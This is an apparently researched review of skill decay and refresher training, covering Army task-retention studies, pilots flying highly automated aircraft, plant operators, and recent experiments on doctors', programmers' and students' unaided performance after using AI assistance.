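The findings on the engineers and the soldiers of 1991 are also compatible if most loss of job knowledge happens in the first six months. Every engineer had been away for at least seven months, so most of the loss would already have happened. Comparing absences of two years and five years would then show little difference, even though comparing two weeks and six months would show a large one.

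### The User's Decision Aid

The Army could not run experiments on every task, so Rose and colleagues used their results to build the User's Decision Aid, a method for predicting how fast soldiers would forget a particular task. An instructor answers ten questions about the task, adds up the points for the answers, and looks up the total in a table. The table gives the percentage of soldiers who should still be able to do the task without error after a given time without practice, up to a year.

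The Navy later adapted the questions, and *Measuring Learning Transfer and Decay From Initial Skill Training* (Sayala, Carey and Stoloff, 2010) gives the range of answers. The example below applies the questions to aligning the telescope on a howitzer. In the Army's test, the soldier had two minutes and had to remember a small correction to the angle of the barrel. The other answers in the example are plausible guesses.

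| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does the soldier have a manual or memory aid? | No |
| How good is it? | Does not apply |
| How many steps are there? | 6 to 10 |
| Do the steps have a fixed order? | All of them |
| Does each step show whether it went right? | A few do |
| Is there a time limit? | Yes, a difficult one |
| How demanding is the thinking? | Complex |
| How many facts must the soldier recall? | A few |
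| How hard are they to remember? | Somewhat hard |
| How much control of movement does it take? | Considerable |

Most of these answers point to fast forgetting. Suppose that the total corresponds to 80 percent of soldiers still able to do the task after one month, 64 percent after two and 51 percent after three. These percentages are invented to show the method. If the commander needs at least 60 percent of the crewmen to be able to align the telescope, the unit falls below that level about ten weeks after training:

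(64 − 60) ÷ (64 − 51) = 0.3, so the date is 2.3 months

The commander should hold the refresher at two months. The calculation holds only if everyone could do the task when training ended. If only 80 percent could, and they forget at the same rate, 64 percent of the unit can do it after one month and 51 percent after two. The unit then needs its refresher at 1.3 months instead of 2.3, so making sure everyone has learned the task by the end of training would let the unit wait a month longer.

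The ten answers also suggest easier remedies than more practice. Soldiers would not have to remember the correction if it were printed on a card, and the mechanics' results show how much a good manual can help. The card only helps if soldiers have it, and time to read it, when they need the skill.

#### How well the predictions held

In the gunners' experiment, the correlation between predicted and actual performance was about 0.90, where 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly. For the infantrymen, it was between 0.80 and 0.90 after two months. These correlations are very high for a method that takes an instructor a few minutes, and they suggest that the aid is good at ranking tasks from most to least durable.

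Setting a date for refresher training requires accurate pass rates as well as a correct ranking of tasks. If the aid predicted that 90, 70 and 50 percent of soldiers would pass three tests, and 70, 50 and 30 percent did, the correlation would be 1, but every refresher would come too late. Rose and colleagues had also rewritten the questions and changed the points several times to fit their retention data, which tends to make a method look more accurate than it is when they then test it on similar tasks. They last tested the gunners in January 1984, seven months after training, so the predictions for the rest of the year go beyond their evidence.

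The aid also predicts only group performance, so a commander can use it to estimate that about a third of the crewmen will fail, but not to identify which ones.

The Navy's version has had a much weaker test. Panels of senior staff answered its questions for 99 skills in three shipboard trades, then judged how likely sailors were to lose each skill after six months without use. The scores from the questions had a correlation of −0.70 with the judgments, which is negative because a high score means good retention. But the same people gave both, so the result shows only that their opinions were consistent. Sayala and colleagues recommended performance tests as the next step.

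### Digital and diagnostic skills

Backing up an AI system is more like tracing an electronic fault than firing a gun, and there is less military evidence on technicians' skills than on gunners'. But the Navy panels expected technicians' skills to fade fast. Of the 17 skills they rated most at risk, 15 were those of the technicians who maintain a ship's internal communications, including reading electronic diagrams, converting numbers for digital logic, and finding faults in power supplies. The panels expected sailors to keep most mechanical engine-room skills. Each trade had its own panel, so the difference may be partly due to who did the rating.

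Wisher and colleagues describe an earlier study of soldiers who operated a battlefield communications network. Soldiers who understood how the network worked had better recall of the complex procedures for running it. One explanation is that a person who knows what a step is for can work it out after forgetting it. Another is that these soldiers were more able or better trained.

The results for combat engineers are a partial test of whether understanding protects a skill. Their written scores before retraining barely correlated with how well they did the tasks afterwards (0.09), but their written scores after retraining correlated more strongly (0.31). Everyone had just seen a demonstration, though, which would have helped the men who knew least. To find out whether understanding helps, researchers would have to teach it to one group of operators but not another, and test both groups months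 later without a demonstration.

### Do long procedures fade faster?

The Army's researchers found that the more steps a task has, the fewer soldiers remember it, but Tatel's meta-analysis found that people keep their accuracy better on tasks with many steps. The two findings lead to opposite predictions about how well employees will remember a 20-step emergency procedure.

Much of the conflict probably comes from the scoring. The Army usually counts the soldiers who complete a task without an error, while Tatel compared average scores. The two measures can differ widely for the same performance. The gunners got 83 percent of the steps right when they selected ammunition, but only 35 percent of the gunners made no mistake. After two months, the mechanics still did nearly every step correctly, but on some tasks fewer of them finished without an error.

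A long procedure gives a person more chances to slip. Suppose that, after a break, soldiers have a 95 percent chance of getting each step right in a five-step task and a 98 percent chance in a 20-step task. If mistakes on different steps are independent, the shares who make no mistake are:

5 steps: 0.95⁵ = 77 percent

20 steps: 0.98²⁰ = 67 percent

The soldiers remember a larger share of the steps in the long task but fail it more often, so both findings can be true. Real mistakes are seldom independent, since someone who forgets one step may well forget the next. This would narrow the gap between the two measures but not remove it.

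The tasks differ too. In Tatel's data, short tasks were more likely than long ones to be laboratory exercises, whereas the Army compared real procedures with one another. The Army's comparison is therefore more relevant to a workplace, although its longer tasks may also have been harder in other ways.

The right measure depends on the consequences of a mistake. If one missed step can set off a mine or leave a valve open, the right measure is the share of people who make no errors, and a long procedure needs more frequent practice or a checklist. The average score is more useful for a task like reviewing, where someone who finds 18 of 20 faults has still done most of the job. Length alone is no reason to practice such a task more often.

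### How armies set their intervals

Very little of this research seems to have influenced the rules. Bodilly, Fernandez and colleagues (1986), at the RAND research institute, reviewed what was known about skill retention in the Individual Ready Reserve and proposed a programme of research to guide its training. Around the same time, the Department of Defense told the Army to measure how fast these reservists lost their skills, work out when they needed refreshers, and start giving them by the 1988 financial year. According to *Individual Ready Reserve*, a 1990 report by GAO, Congress's audit office, the Army did not do so. Most of the reservists received no training, but a small number of officers and reservists took several courses each.

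After the Gulf War, the Army still sorted recalled reservists only by how long they had been away. Those who had been out for up to 12 or 18 months would get a course of about two weeks, and others would get about four weeks or retrain completely. Wisher and colleagues found little research behind the 12-month limit. In 2023, a NATO review similarly judged that the standard intervals for refresher training in general are based on experience and available resources rather than concrete evidence.

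## Simulator tests of pilots and plant operators who rely on automation

Most people in the refresher trials and field studies learned a skill and then stopped using it. Airline pilots, by contrast, are experts who work in the cockpit every week but seldom fly by hand, because computers do most of the flying. Their situation is much closer to that of a programmer who supervises an AI system all day and rarely checks code unaided.

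Pilots who follow each step the computer takes and work out what it should do next may be maintaining some of their skill, while those who set it up and think about something else probably aren't. Tests of these pilots can therefore show which parts of a skill pilots retain when they only supervise the computer.

### Hand control and the thinking behind it

In the best-known of these tests, reported in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014), 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots flew a simulator at NASA. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying, including 623 in the past year. They flew some stretches on autopilot and others by hand, either with a flight director (a display that calculates which way to steer) or with only the basic instruments.

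The pilots mostly flew well by hand. While flying the arrival by hand, they went off course once in 96 opportunities. They missed 18 of 96 speed targets by more than 10 knots and 10 of 96 altitudes by more than 300 feet. On autopilot they missed 4 of 48 speeds and 1 of 48 altitudes, but these differences from hand flying were not statistically significant. They missed a larger share of speed targets, 14 of 64, when they had to abandon a landing and climb away.

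The pilots had much more trouble when they lost the flight management computer, which stores the route and steers the aircraft along it. They then had to navigate with charts and radio beacons.

| Navigation task | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Tune the radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Set the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum height | 3 of 16 |
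| Recognise the point for abandoning the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Fly the right heading afterwards | 6 of 16 |

Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error of this kind. The pilots lost track of where they were and what came next, though nearly all of them could still operate the radio equipment. Four pilots read an altitude aloud from the chart and then failed to descend to it.

These figures don't measure how much skill the pilots had lost, because the pilots hadn't taken the same test earlier in their careers. The comparison between hand control and navigation is also not quite fair. Eleven of the 16 said they at least sometimes switched off the autopilot to keep in practice, although only two also switched off the flight director. None ever practised navigating by beacons alone. They may have navigated badly from lack of practice rather than because thinking skills fade faster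 than hand control.

An older experiment suggests that the type of skill matters too. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments and tested them after four months without any flying. Gawron reports that the trainees lost more skill in procedures than in controlling the aircraft, although they had gone equally long without practising either. The loss was also greater for emergency procedures than for routine ones.

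#### Faulty instruments

Casner and colleagues also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument faults, then gave their pilots three such faults. The pilots noticed a problem in 47 of 48 cases but often did not identify it in time.

When one altimeter began to lag, 11 of the 16 pilots checked it against the others in the cockpit. Twelve pilots, including all five who did not check, strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When a heading indicator went wrong, nine worked out the cause and six flew off course.

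The hardest fault made every airspeed reading in the cockpit wrong. All but one of the pilots followed the false reading until the stall warning went off, which signals that the wings are close to losing lift. Fourteen lowered the nose in response, but only five added power. Half the pilots resolved the problem after at most two warnings, and the rest had 4 to 13.

Seven of the pilots said their airline's regular training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings, but they did no better than the others on any of the three faults. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may repeat a few familiar failures. If so, pilots learn to recognise those failures and get little practice at diagnosis.

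The pilots probably noticed the faults sooner than they would have on a real flight, such as at the end of an uneventful night, because people in a simulator expect something to break. The test is therefore better evidence of how pilots diagnose a fault they have noticed than of whether they would notice it.

#### Does supervision keep the skill alive?

An experimenter asked the pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. They were thinking about something else 20 percent of the time when the autopilot was on and 7 percent of the time when they flew by hand on basic instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56) and set off more stall warnings when the airspeed reading failed (correlation 0.76).

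Casner and colleagues take this as a sign that pilots who stop following the automation lose the skills it replaces. They may be right, but they measured attention and errors on the same day, so a pilot who was tired or easily distracted would have scored badly on both without having lost any skill. With 16 pilots, the true correlation with navigation errors could also be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

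Even if the explanation is correct, telling people to pay closer attention may not help much. Casner and colleagues recommend more active monitoring, but they doubt whether people can keep their minds on a system that seldom fails. They also recommend practicing navigation and diagnosis more often, for which a desktop simulator may be good enough.

### Recent practice and total experience

The 747 pilots were too few and too alike to show whether recent practice or a long career matters more. *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (Ebbatson, 2009) compared these two factors in 66 Boeing 737 pilots at a British low-fare airline. Ebbatson and his colleagues published the results as a journal article in 2010. The pilots' commercial experience ranged from 500 to 17,900 hours. They had flown an average of three approaches by hand in the past month, though some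 had flown none and others ten.

Each pilot flew a simulator approach in a crosswind with one engine shut down and the autopilot, flight director and automatic throttle switched off. Cloud hid the runway, so they had to abandon the landing and climb away on the remaining engine. An examiner judged that 22 percent of the pilots flew tolerably but weakly.

Total flying hours did not predict any performance measure. Pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the past month held their speed more steadily on the way down. The correlation between the number of approaches and the variation in speed was −0.44, a moderate link that accounts for about a fifth of the differences between pilots in how steadily they held their speed. The link is still worrying because poor speed control contributes to many accidents in which pilots mishandle the aircraft.

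Ebbatson concluded that recent practice matters more than hand-flying accumulated over a career, but his evidence is weaker than it looks. He reports 12 significant links with recent practice and six with career hours on less automated aircraft. However, his p-values show that he used a more lenient, one-sided test for recent practice. Only five of those 12 links are significant under the two-sided test he used for career hours. He also had more than 70 measures, so three or four links of each kind could have arisen by chance.

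The link with speed is the strongest evidence for his conclusion, and it easily passes the stricter test. Career hours predicted only how pilots moved the controls, not how closely the aircraft kept to its speed or path.

Pilots also partly choose how often they fly by hand. Those who are good at it may switch off the autopilot more often because they are confident, in which case skill would be causing the practice. The test probably made the pilots look more alike than they are, because they had volunteered, had just passed their yearly check in the same simulator, and knew in advance which systems would be missing.

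#### Short-haul and long-haul pilots

Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, avoided some of these problems. An airline's roster department picked 126 of its Airbus pilots at random. How often they landed depended largely on the type of route they flew, since a short-haul crew may land several times a day while a long-haul crew spends most of its hours cruising. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018), in *Stirring the Pot*, give the averages for each group.

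| Group | Pilots | Landings in past 30 days | Total flying hours | Years since flight school |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 16.1 | 3,438 | 5.8 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 16.6 | 11,276 | 18.1 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 2.4 | 7,204 | 12.2 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 3.5 | 14,969 | 24.4 |

In a simulator test, the autopilot and flight director failed eight minutes before touchdown, and the pilots had to follow the runway's radio beams by hand in gusty wind and low cloud. Whether they flew short-haul or long-haul was the strongest predictor of how closely they followed the beams, ahead of total hours, hours on the type of aircraft and years since flight school. Long-haul captains had more than four times the flying hours of short-haul first officers, but this experience did not make up for their lack of recent landings.

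Instruments show distance from the beam in units called dots, and a pilot must stay within one dot to pass a licence test. Between 1,000 and 270 feet, where accuracy matters most, short-haul pilots were typically 0.17 or 0.18 dots from the correct descent path, depending on how actively they corrected their errors. Long-haul pilots were 0.31 to 0.41 dots away. Most pilots in both groups were therefore well within the one-dot limit.

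An average doesn't show which pilots come close to failing. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers from a major European airline, many of whom probably belong to the same 126. Seven of the captains and two of the first officers deviated by more than one dot at some point. With so few pilots exceeding one dot, that difference could be due to chance, but the captains' typical deviations were also more than twice as large as the first officers'. An airline that needs every pilot to be able to land by hand has to plan for the roughly one in four captains who deviate by more than one dot.

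The main weakness of the comparison is that the two groups flew different aircraft. Short-haul pilots were tested in an Airbus A320, and long-haul pilots in an A340, which is over four times as heavy and approaches the runway faster. Airbus designs the controls to feel alike, but the two may not be equally easy to fly by hand. The long-haul pilots also moved the stick more and were more likely to move it in two directions at once. This looks like the overcorrection that Bainbridge expected of out-of-practice operators, but *Stirring the Pot* acknowledges that the aircraft could be responsible.

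Ebbatson's pilots all flew the same type of aircraft, so his result can't be due to differences between aircraft. Haslbeck and Hoermann's pilots had little choice about how often they landed, so it is less likely that the more skilled pilots had chosen to practice more. Because the two studies have different flaws and similar results, recent practice probably helps experts fly precisely. But as Gan and Gan point out, none of this research isolates the effect of a change in practice on later performance. To measure that, researchers would have to assign pilots to fly more or fewer approaches by hand and test them before and afterwards.

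#### Why the studies seem to disagree

Casner and colleagues found pilots' hand-flying skills mostly intact, whereas Haslbeck and Hoermann describe them as eroding. Much of the disagreement comes from how each team measured error. Casner's team recorded a course error only when the needle reached the end of its scale, while Haslbeck's measured deviations to a fraction of a dot on the scale. A long-haul pilot could therefore fly less precisely than a short-haul colleague and still make no error by Casner's standard.

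These pilots seem to need little extra practice at flying by hand if the fallback task is to keep the aircraft under control until the autopilot comes back. Landing in bad weather needs more precision, and two to four landings a month do not seem to be enough to maintain it in every pilot.

The studies compared pilots who land often with pilots who land seldom. All of the pilots kept flying, so none of the studies measured retention over a period without practice. The studies also do not support a rule such as "three hand-flown approaches a month," because they did not test whether performance drops sharply below any particular amount of practice.

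### Pilots with less experience

Tests of private pilots, who fly for themselves and often have only a few hundred hours, gave different results on the value of experience. Gawron describes a 1973 study by Hollister and colleagues, who gave private and commercial pilots three test flights. Those with more total flying time did better, but those who had held their certificates longer did worse. The pilots scored best on preflight checks and take-off, which they did on every flight, and worst on stalls and instrument flying, which they rarely practised.

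Total hours mattered in that study but not in Ebbatson's. One likely reason is that pilots learn far more per hour in their first few hundred hours than they do after a thousand. Another is that Ebbatson's pilots had all just passed a professional check, which would have kept the weakest out of his sample.

Seltzer and McBrayer found in 1971 that commercial pilots' scores on a check flight kept falling until about five and a half years after they qualified. To regain proficiency, the commercial pilots needed 25 minutes of instruction on the ground and an hour and a half in the air. The private pilots, who were less experienced, needed 50 minutes on the ground and two and a half hours in the air.

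A study of naval aviators shows a similar advantage. Wilson tested 15 of them on simulated carrier landings, some current and others who had not flown for one or two years. Those who had been away for a year did slightly worse than current pilots, and a second year made no further difference. Pilots with more than 1,100 hours tended to do better. With about five pilots in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate loss.

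Experts therefore seem to lose basic skills slowly and recover them quickly, which is consistent with the theory that an automatic skill hardly decays. But they retain the skills for rarer and more demanding parts of the job much less well. The 747 pilots had all been thoroughly trained to navigate by beacons, but a career of nearly 18,000 hours did not preserve the skill once the computer had taken over the task.

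Occasional practice may not be enough either. In 1967, Caines and Dainoff compared military pilots who had regular flying duties with others who did only "proficiency flying", meant to keep their skills up. The second group had more deficiencies in everything from take-off to navigation and bombing, and those who had done only proficiency flying for two years or more were worse than those who had started it more recently. Pilots had the most trouble with tasks that required them to process a lot of information while working the controls.

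Pilots' own judgment is an uncertain guide to when they need practice. In Ebbatson's sample, 77 percent thought flying an automated aircraft had weakened their skills, but Hollister and colleagues found no link between how highly pilots rated themselves and how well they flew.

### Refreshers for people who run a plant

Running a chemical plant or a power station by hand depends even more on thinking than flying does. A change in temperature or flow affects several other variables, often after a delay, and the operator has to picture what is happening from readings on a screen. Kluge and Frank pointed out in *Counteracting skill decay* that nobody had systematically studied skill decay in automated plants, and they compared four kinds of refresher on a simulated plant.

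Their later work covers refreshers that need no equipment. Kluge, Frank and colleagues (2016), in *Does skill retention benefit from retentivity and symbolic rehearsal?*, compared two ways of rehearsing a procedure mentally and examined whether people who are good at memorising and reproducing information keep the skill better. Kluge, Silbert and colleagues (2019), in *Retention of a standard operating procedure under the influence of social stress*, added the pressure of being judged by others, which makes the test more like a real emergency.

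Short refreshers seem worthwhile. Ruhr University Bochum (2022) reports that even minor ones affect complex cognitive skills. According to Marina Klostermann, one of the researchers, people with more experience, ability and motivation are more likely to keep such skills and apply them to new situations. *What should I do now?* reports that 24 trainee technicians in the chemical industry who refreshed their emergency skills in virtual reality made fewer errors and responded faster. Experienced operators might gain more or less from the same session.

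The older experiments in Gawron's review are more specific about which kind of practice preserves which part of a task:

| Kind of practice | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Practising parts of the task separately | Following a procedure | Preserved more than practising the whole task |
| Practising the whole task | Tracking a target | Preserved more than practising parts |
| An extra session at four weeks | Operating a missile launch panel | More correct steps at six weeks than with no session in between |
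| Training on an unpowered or mock panel | Operating the same kind of panel | Retained as well as training on a working one |
| Rehearsing with static displays | Landing a simulated spacecraft after four months | No crashes and no significant loss |
| Training with mental imagery | Reacting to signals | Faster or better responses, mainly in the first trials |

The results suggest that an employer can use an inexpensive mock-up or pictures to help workers remember the order of steps. Control that depends on timing is better practised as a whole. The advantage of imagery in the first trials is also encouraging for fallback skills, because the first attempt is the one that counts. But most participants were students or recruits doing simple tasks, and the experiments with mock panels and imagery tested initial learning, not refresher practice.

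Whether practice helps, and which kind works best, depends on how much people trained originally. In the tracking experiment, practising the whole task was best for people who had trained for up to five days, and practising parts of it was best for those who had trained for eight. Neither kind made any difference for those who had trained for ten. So experts may gain little from rehearsing the parts of a job they already do well.

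People do not always forget procedures quickly. In 1978, Johnson taught people to run a paint conveyor, which took 83 steps in sequence and 24 numerical settings, and found no significant loss after 70 days. This was true whether they had trained on the real controls, with pencil and paper, or by making the movements without seeing the display. The result is a reason for employers to test how well operators remember a long procedure before assuming that everyone needs a monthly refresher.

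### What a drill should contain

The pilots made their worst errors in deciding what was happening and what to do next, so a drill that trains only hand movements would miss their main weakness. To practise diagnosis, people need faults they have not seen before. An airline that repeats the same altimeter failure every six months teaches its pilots to recognise that particular failure, which may be why training made no difference to the 747 pilots. Likewise, a programmer who practises finding errors that an AI tool missed should get different planted errors each time, and some sessions should contain none, so that he also has to decide whether anything is wrong.

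But practising diagnosis at a desk is not enough for a job that also involves working the controls. With false airspeed readings, pilots had to keep flying while they worked out which instruments to trust, and many managed only part of the response. Caines and Dainoff's military pilots also had the most trouble when they had to do both at once. At least some drills should therefore cover the whole takeover, from the first odd reading to a safe landing or shutdown.

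Practice has to be done with the aid off. Casner and colleagues think that steering by the flight director's instructions probably does too little to maintain a pilot's ability to read the basic instruments. A pilot may count such a flight as manual practice even though a computer has made most of the decisions. An AI tool that highlights suspicious lines of code would undermine a reviewer's practice in the same way.

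Different parts of the takeover may also need practice at different intervals. In a 1972 experiment that Gawron describes, Sitterley and Berge trained people to fly a simulated spacecraft into orbit and to handle emergencies on the way. The trainees' control of the spacecraft declined moderately over the first three months, but their performance of the procedures had dropped sharply after one month. An employer could reasonably start with short exercises in procedures and diagnosis every month and practice of a full takeover every three months, then adjust both intervals based on how people do on the first attempt.

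## Studies of unaided performance after AI use

Since 2025, researchers have tested how doctors, programmers and students perform without AI after a period of using it. Many did worse than before, or worse than people who had never used it. These results can have three different causes, but commentators often call every case deskilling.

Deskilling, in the strict sense, is the loss of a skill that someone once had. A person who learned the job with AI may never have acquired the skill, which Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) call never-skilling in *AI as Teammate*. Another person may still have the skill but make less effort because they are used to having help. Refresher practice can restore a lost skill, but someone who never learned it needs a proper course, and someone who is making less effort may not need practice at all.

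To detect deskilling, researchers have to test the same people before and after a period of AI use and make sure they try equally hard both times. To detect never-skilling, researchers can compare beginners who learn something new with AI to beginners who learn it without. Reduced effort can appear within minutes, far too soon for anyone to have forgotten much.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence on experienced workers. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

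In late 2021, four Polish clinics installed an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen during colonoscopies. The system was on some days and off others because the clinics were in a randomised trial. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before installation with those done without it in the three months after, leaving out the first 100 at each clinic while the doctors got used to the system. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience.

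| Examinations without AI | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 795 | 648 |
| Found at least one adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas per examination | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Examinations that found cancer | 6 | 8 |

The detection rate fell by 6 percentage points, or about a fifth. The 95 percent confidence interval is 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made almost no difference.

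#### The objections

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) lists the main objections to the study: the patients differed before and after, there were only 19 doctors, the secondary outcomes did not fall significantly, and the study gives no withdrawal times (how long the doctor spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the instrument out).

The difference in patients is the most serious of these. Budzyń and colleagues point out that the later group included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, so detection should have risen. But the later patients were also slightly younger, and the clinics recorded no reason for more than a third of the examinations. Poland also suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more people from their waiting lists, and those people may have had fewer adenomas. *Augmentation or erosion?*,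 a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation as a possible explanation.

The examinations done with AI also suggest that the doctors' skills declined, though not decisively. After installation, doctors using the system found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, compared with 28.4 percent when they worked unaided a few months earlier. Yet in a randomised trial the same device had raised detection by about a fifth. The later patients could have had fewer adenomas, which would lower detection rates both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues think it more likely that the doctors had got worse and the AI only partly made up for it. They add that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already declined.

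The missing withdrawal times matter because the clinics got much busier, going from 795 examinations in the first period to 1,382 in the second. If the doctors hurried, they would have missed more adenomas even if they had never used AI.

The objection about secondary outcomes is weaker. Adenomas per examination also fell by a fifth, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Advanced adenomas were so rare that the study could have missed a fall of nearly half.

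The drop was also much larger among the five women than among the 14 men. The women's detection rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, and the men's from 25.2 to 22.4 percent. If each group had kept its earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients, and the women account for roughly two-thirds of that shortfall. Some of this may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high scores to be followed by ordinary ones. Budzyń and colleagues accept that this is possible at the clinics that started highest. But it can't easily explain the overall drop, because detection fell at all four clinics, including the two that started low.

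#### The authors' replies

Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that a drop of this size, at several centres and among most of the doctors, pointed to "a genuine change in behavior." They were more cautious in December 2025, when they and their colleague Yuichi Mori answered three letters to the journal. They called the study hypothesis-generating and said the field needed trials to find out whether the effect was real. They did not discuss the patients or the withdrawal times, which the original paper had listed as limitations.

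In one of the letters, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors who rely on the AI to spot growths may focus more on other parts of the job, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. They call this skill reallocation, and consider it harmful only if the hospital fails to preserve the abilities it needs when the AI is off or wrong.

#### Was it skill decay?

Even if the fall is real, lack of practice is an unlikely cause. The doctors still did 47 percent of their examinations without AI. They did 648 unaided examinations, not far short of the 795 they had done before, and the 648 excludes any among the first 100 at each clinic. Nothing in the research on skill decay suggests that a doctor with decades of experience would lose a fifth of their ability in three months while practising almost as much as before.

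Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who rely on AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less while an AI system was checking for polyps. The study can't separate reduced effort from lost skill, since it measured only what the doctors found. But if effort or searching habits are the problem, adding unaided cases may not solve it, because the doctors in the study already had many.

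### Later colonoscopy studies

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then with the AI removed entirely. Mori also co-wrote the Polish study. The trial measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

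| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing access to the AI. Among the experienced doctors, the true rate after removal could plausibly be between about 23 and 31 percent. That range narrowly excludes a fall as large as the one in the Polish study, but includes a fall of four or five points.

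This does not prove that the skill is safe. The AI made no difference to the experienced doctors even while it was on, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have disliked it, so they may never have depended on it. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, and on average did their last examinations about two years after their first, so ordinary improvement could have hidden a loss. Some of them did fewer than 20 examinations in the final phase. The study also had no comparison group that never used AI.

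Pedersen and colleagues think the two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors worked with AI on some days and without it on others, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. An effect that fades after people stop using AI altogether would appear in the first study but not the second. That sounds more like a habit than a lost skill, but it still matters when planning for breakdowns, which happen while people are still used to the tool. The Polish conditions are therefore more relevant to that planning.

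A longer study in Japan also found no decline. Okumura and colleagues, in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), compared 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at a centre that had installed AI in half its examination rooms. Doctors who started with high detection rates got better even in the rooms without AI, and the others stayed about the same. Here too the doctors kept working both with and without AI, so the study tested the effect of AI on people who had regular unaided practice, not the effect of disuse.

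Henry and East pointed out in a letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), that doctors in the Japanese study had found significantly more invasive cancers without AI than with it. They suspect that the system draws attention to trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team answered that the numbers were small (31 cancers against 16) and that the patients probably differed in ways the matching had missed. If Henry and East are right, the harm occurs while doctors are using the AI, which is a different problem from losing the ability to work without it.

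### Experiments that give AI help and then remove it

The colonoscopy studies observed people at work. Experiments can randomly assign people to use AI or work without it, so the results don't depend on who chose to use it, but most have tested learners.

Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave high school students unrestricted access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. These students did better than a control group during practice (*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, 2026), but after four 90-minute sessions they scored 17 percent lower than the control group on exams without AI (Park, Kim and Han, *The enrichment paradox*, 2026). A version of the GPT-4 tutor that gave hints instead of answers removed most or all of the harm.

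Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a similar experiment on 52 software engineers who had to learn an unfamiliar programming library. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that those with AI scored 17 percent lower on a quiz afterwards, a standardized difference of 0.74, and did not finish their tasks significantly faster. They were worse at reading and debugging code, which a reviewer has to do when the AI makes a mistake. Screen recordings showed that people who engaged with the AI's answers learned more than those who handed the work over, but participants chose how to use the AI, so the better learners may simply have asked better questions. *Brainrot* (2026) calls the participants novices and *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* calls them professionals, but the difference hardly matters here because none of them knew the library.

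Both experiments detect never-skilling, the failure to learn a skill in the first place. No participant had mastered the material beforehand, so the gap can't reflect lost mastery, though reduced effort on the test might explain part of it. A refresher interval does not apply to these people because they have no trained level to return to. An employer who wants a programmer to be able to take over a system built with an unfamiliar library would first have to make sure the programmer learns the library.

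AI help doesn't always harm learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports a supervised trial of 211 people in which access to an AI assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, with most of the gain remaining after a week. The people who gained had mostly asked the assistant to explain things, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had access. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI detection did better in their later colonoscopies than doctors who trained without it, though the study included only six doctors.

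#### Effort after a few minutes of help

Liu and colleagues come closest to isolating the role of effort. In the first experiment of *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people solved fraction problems, and 191 chosen at random had an AI assistant that would give the answer if they typed "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. The people who had used the assistant did worse and gave up more readily than those who had never had it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a series of such trials, with 1,222 participants in all, in which the average loss in performance was about 0.42 standard deviations and occurred mainly among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints.

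People don't forget how to add fractions in a few minutes, so some of the loss must come from reduced effort. Some probably comes from the lack of a warm-up, since the control group had just solved a run of similar problems by hand. Either effect would hurt a worker whose tool fails in the middle of a task, but the loss is not evidence of how often that worker should practise.

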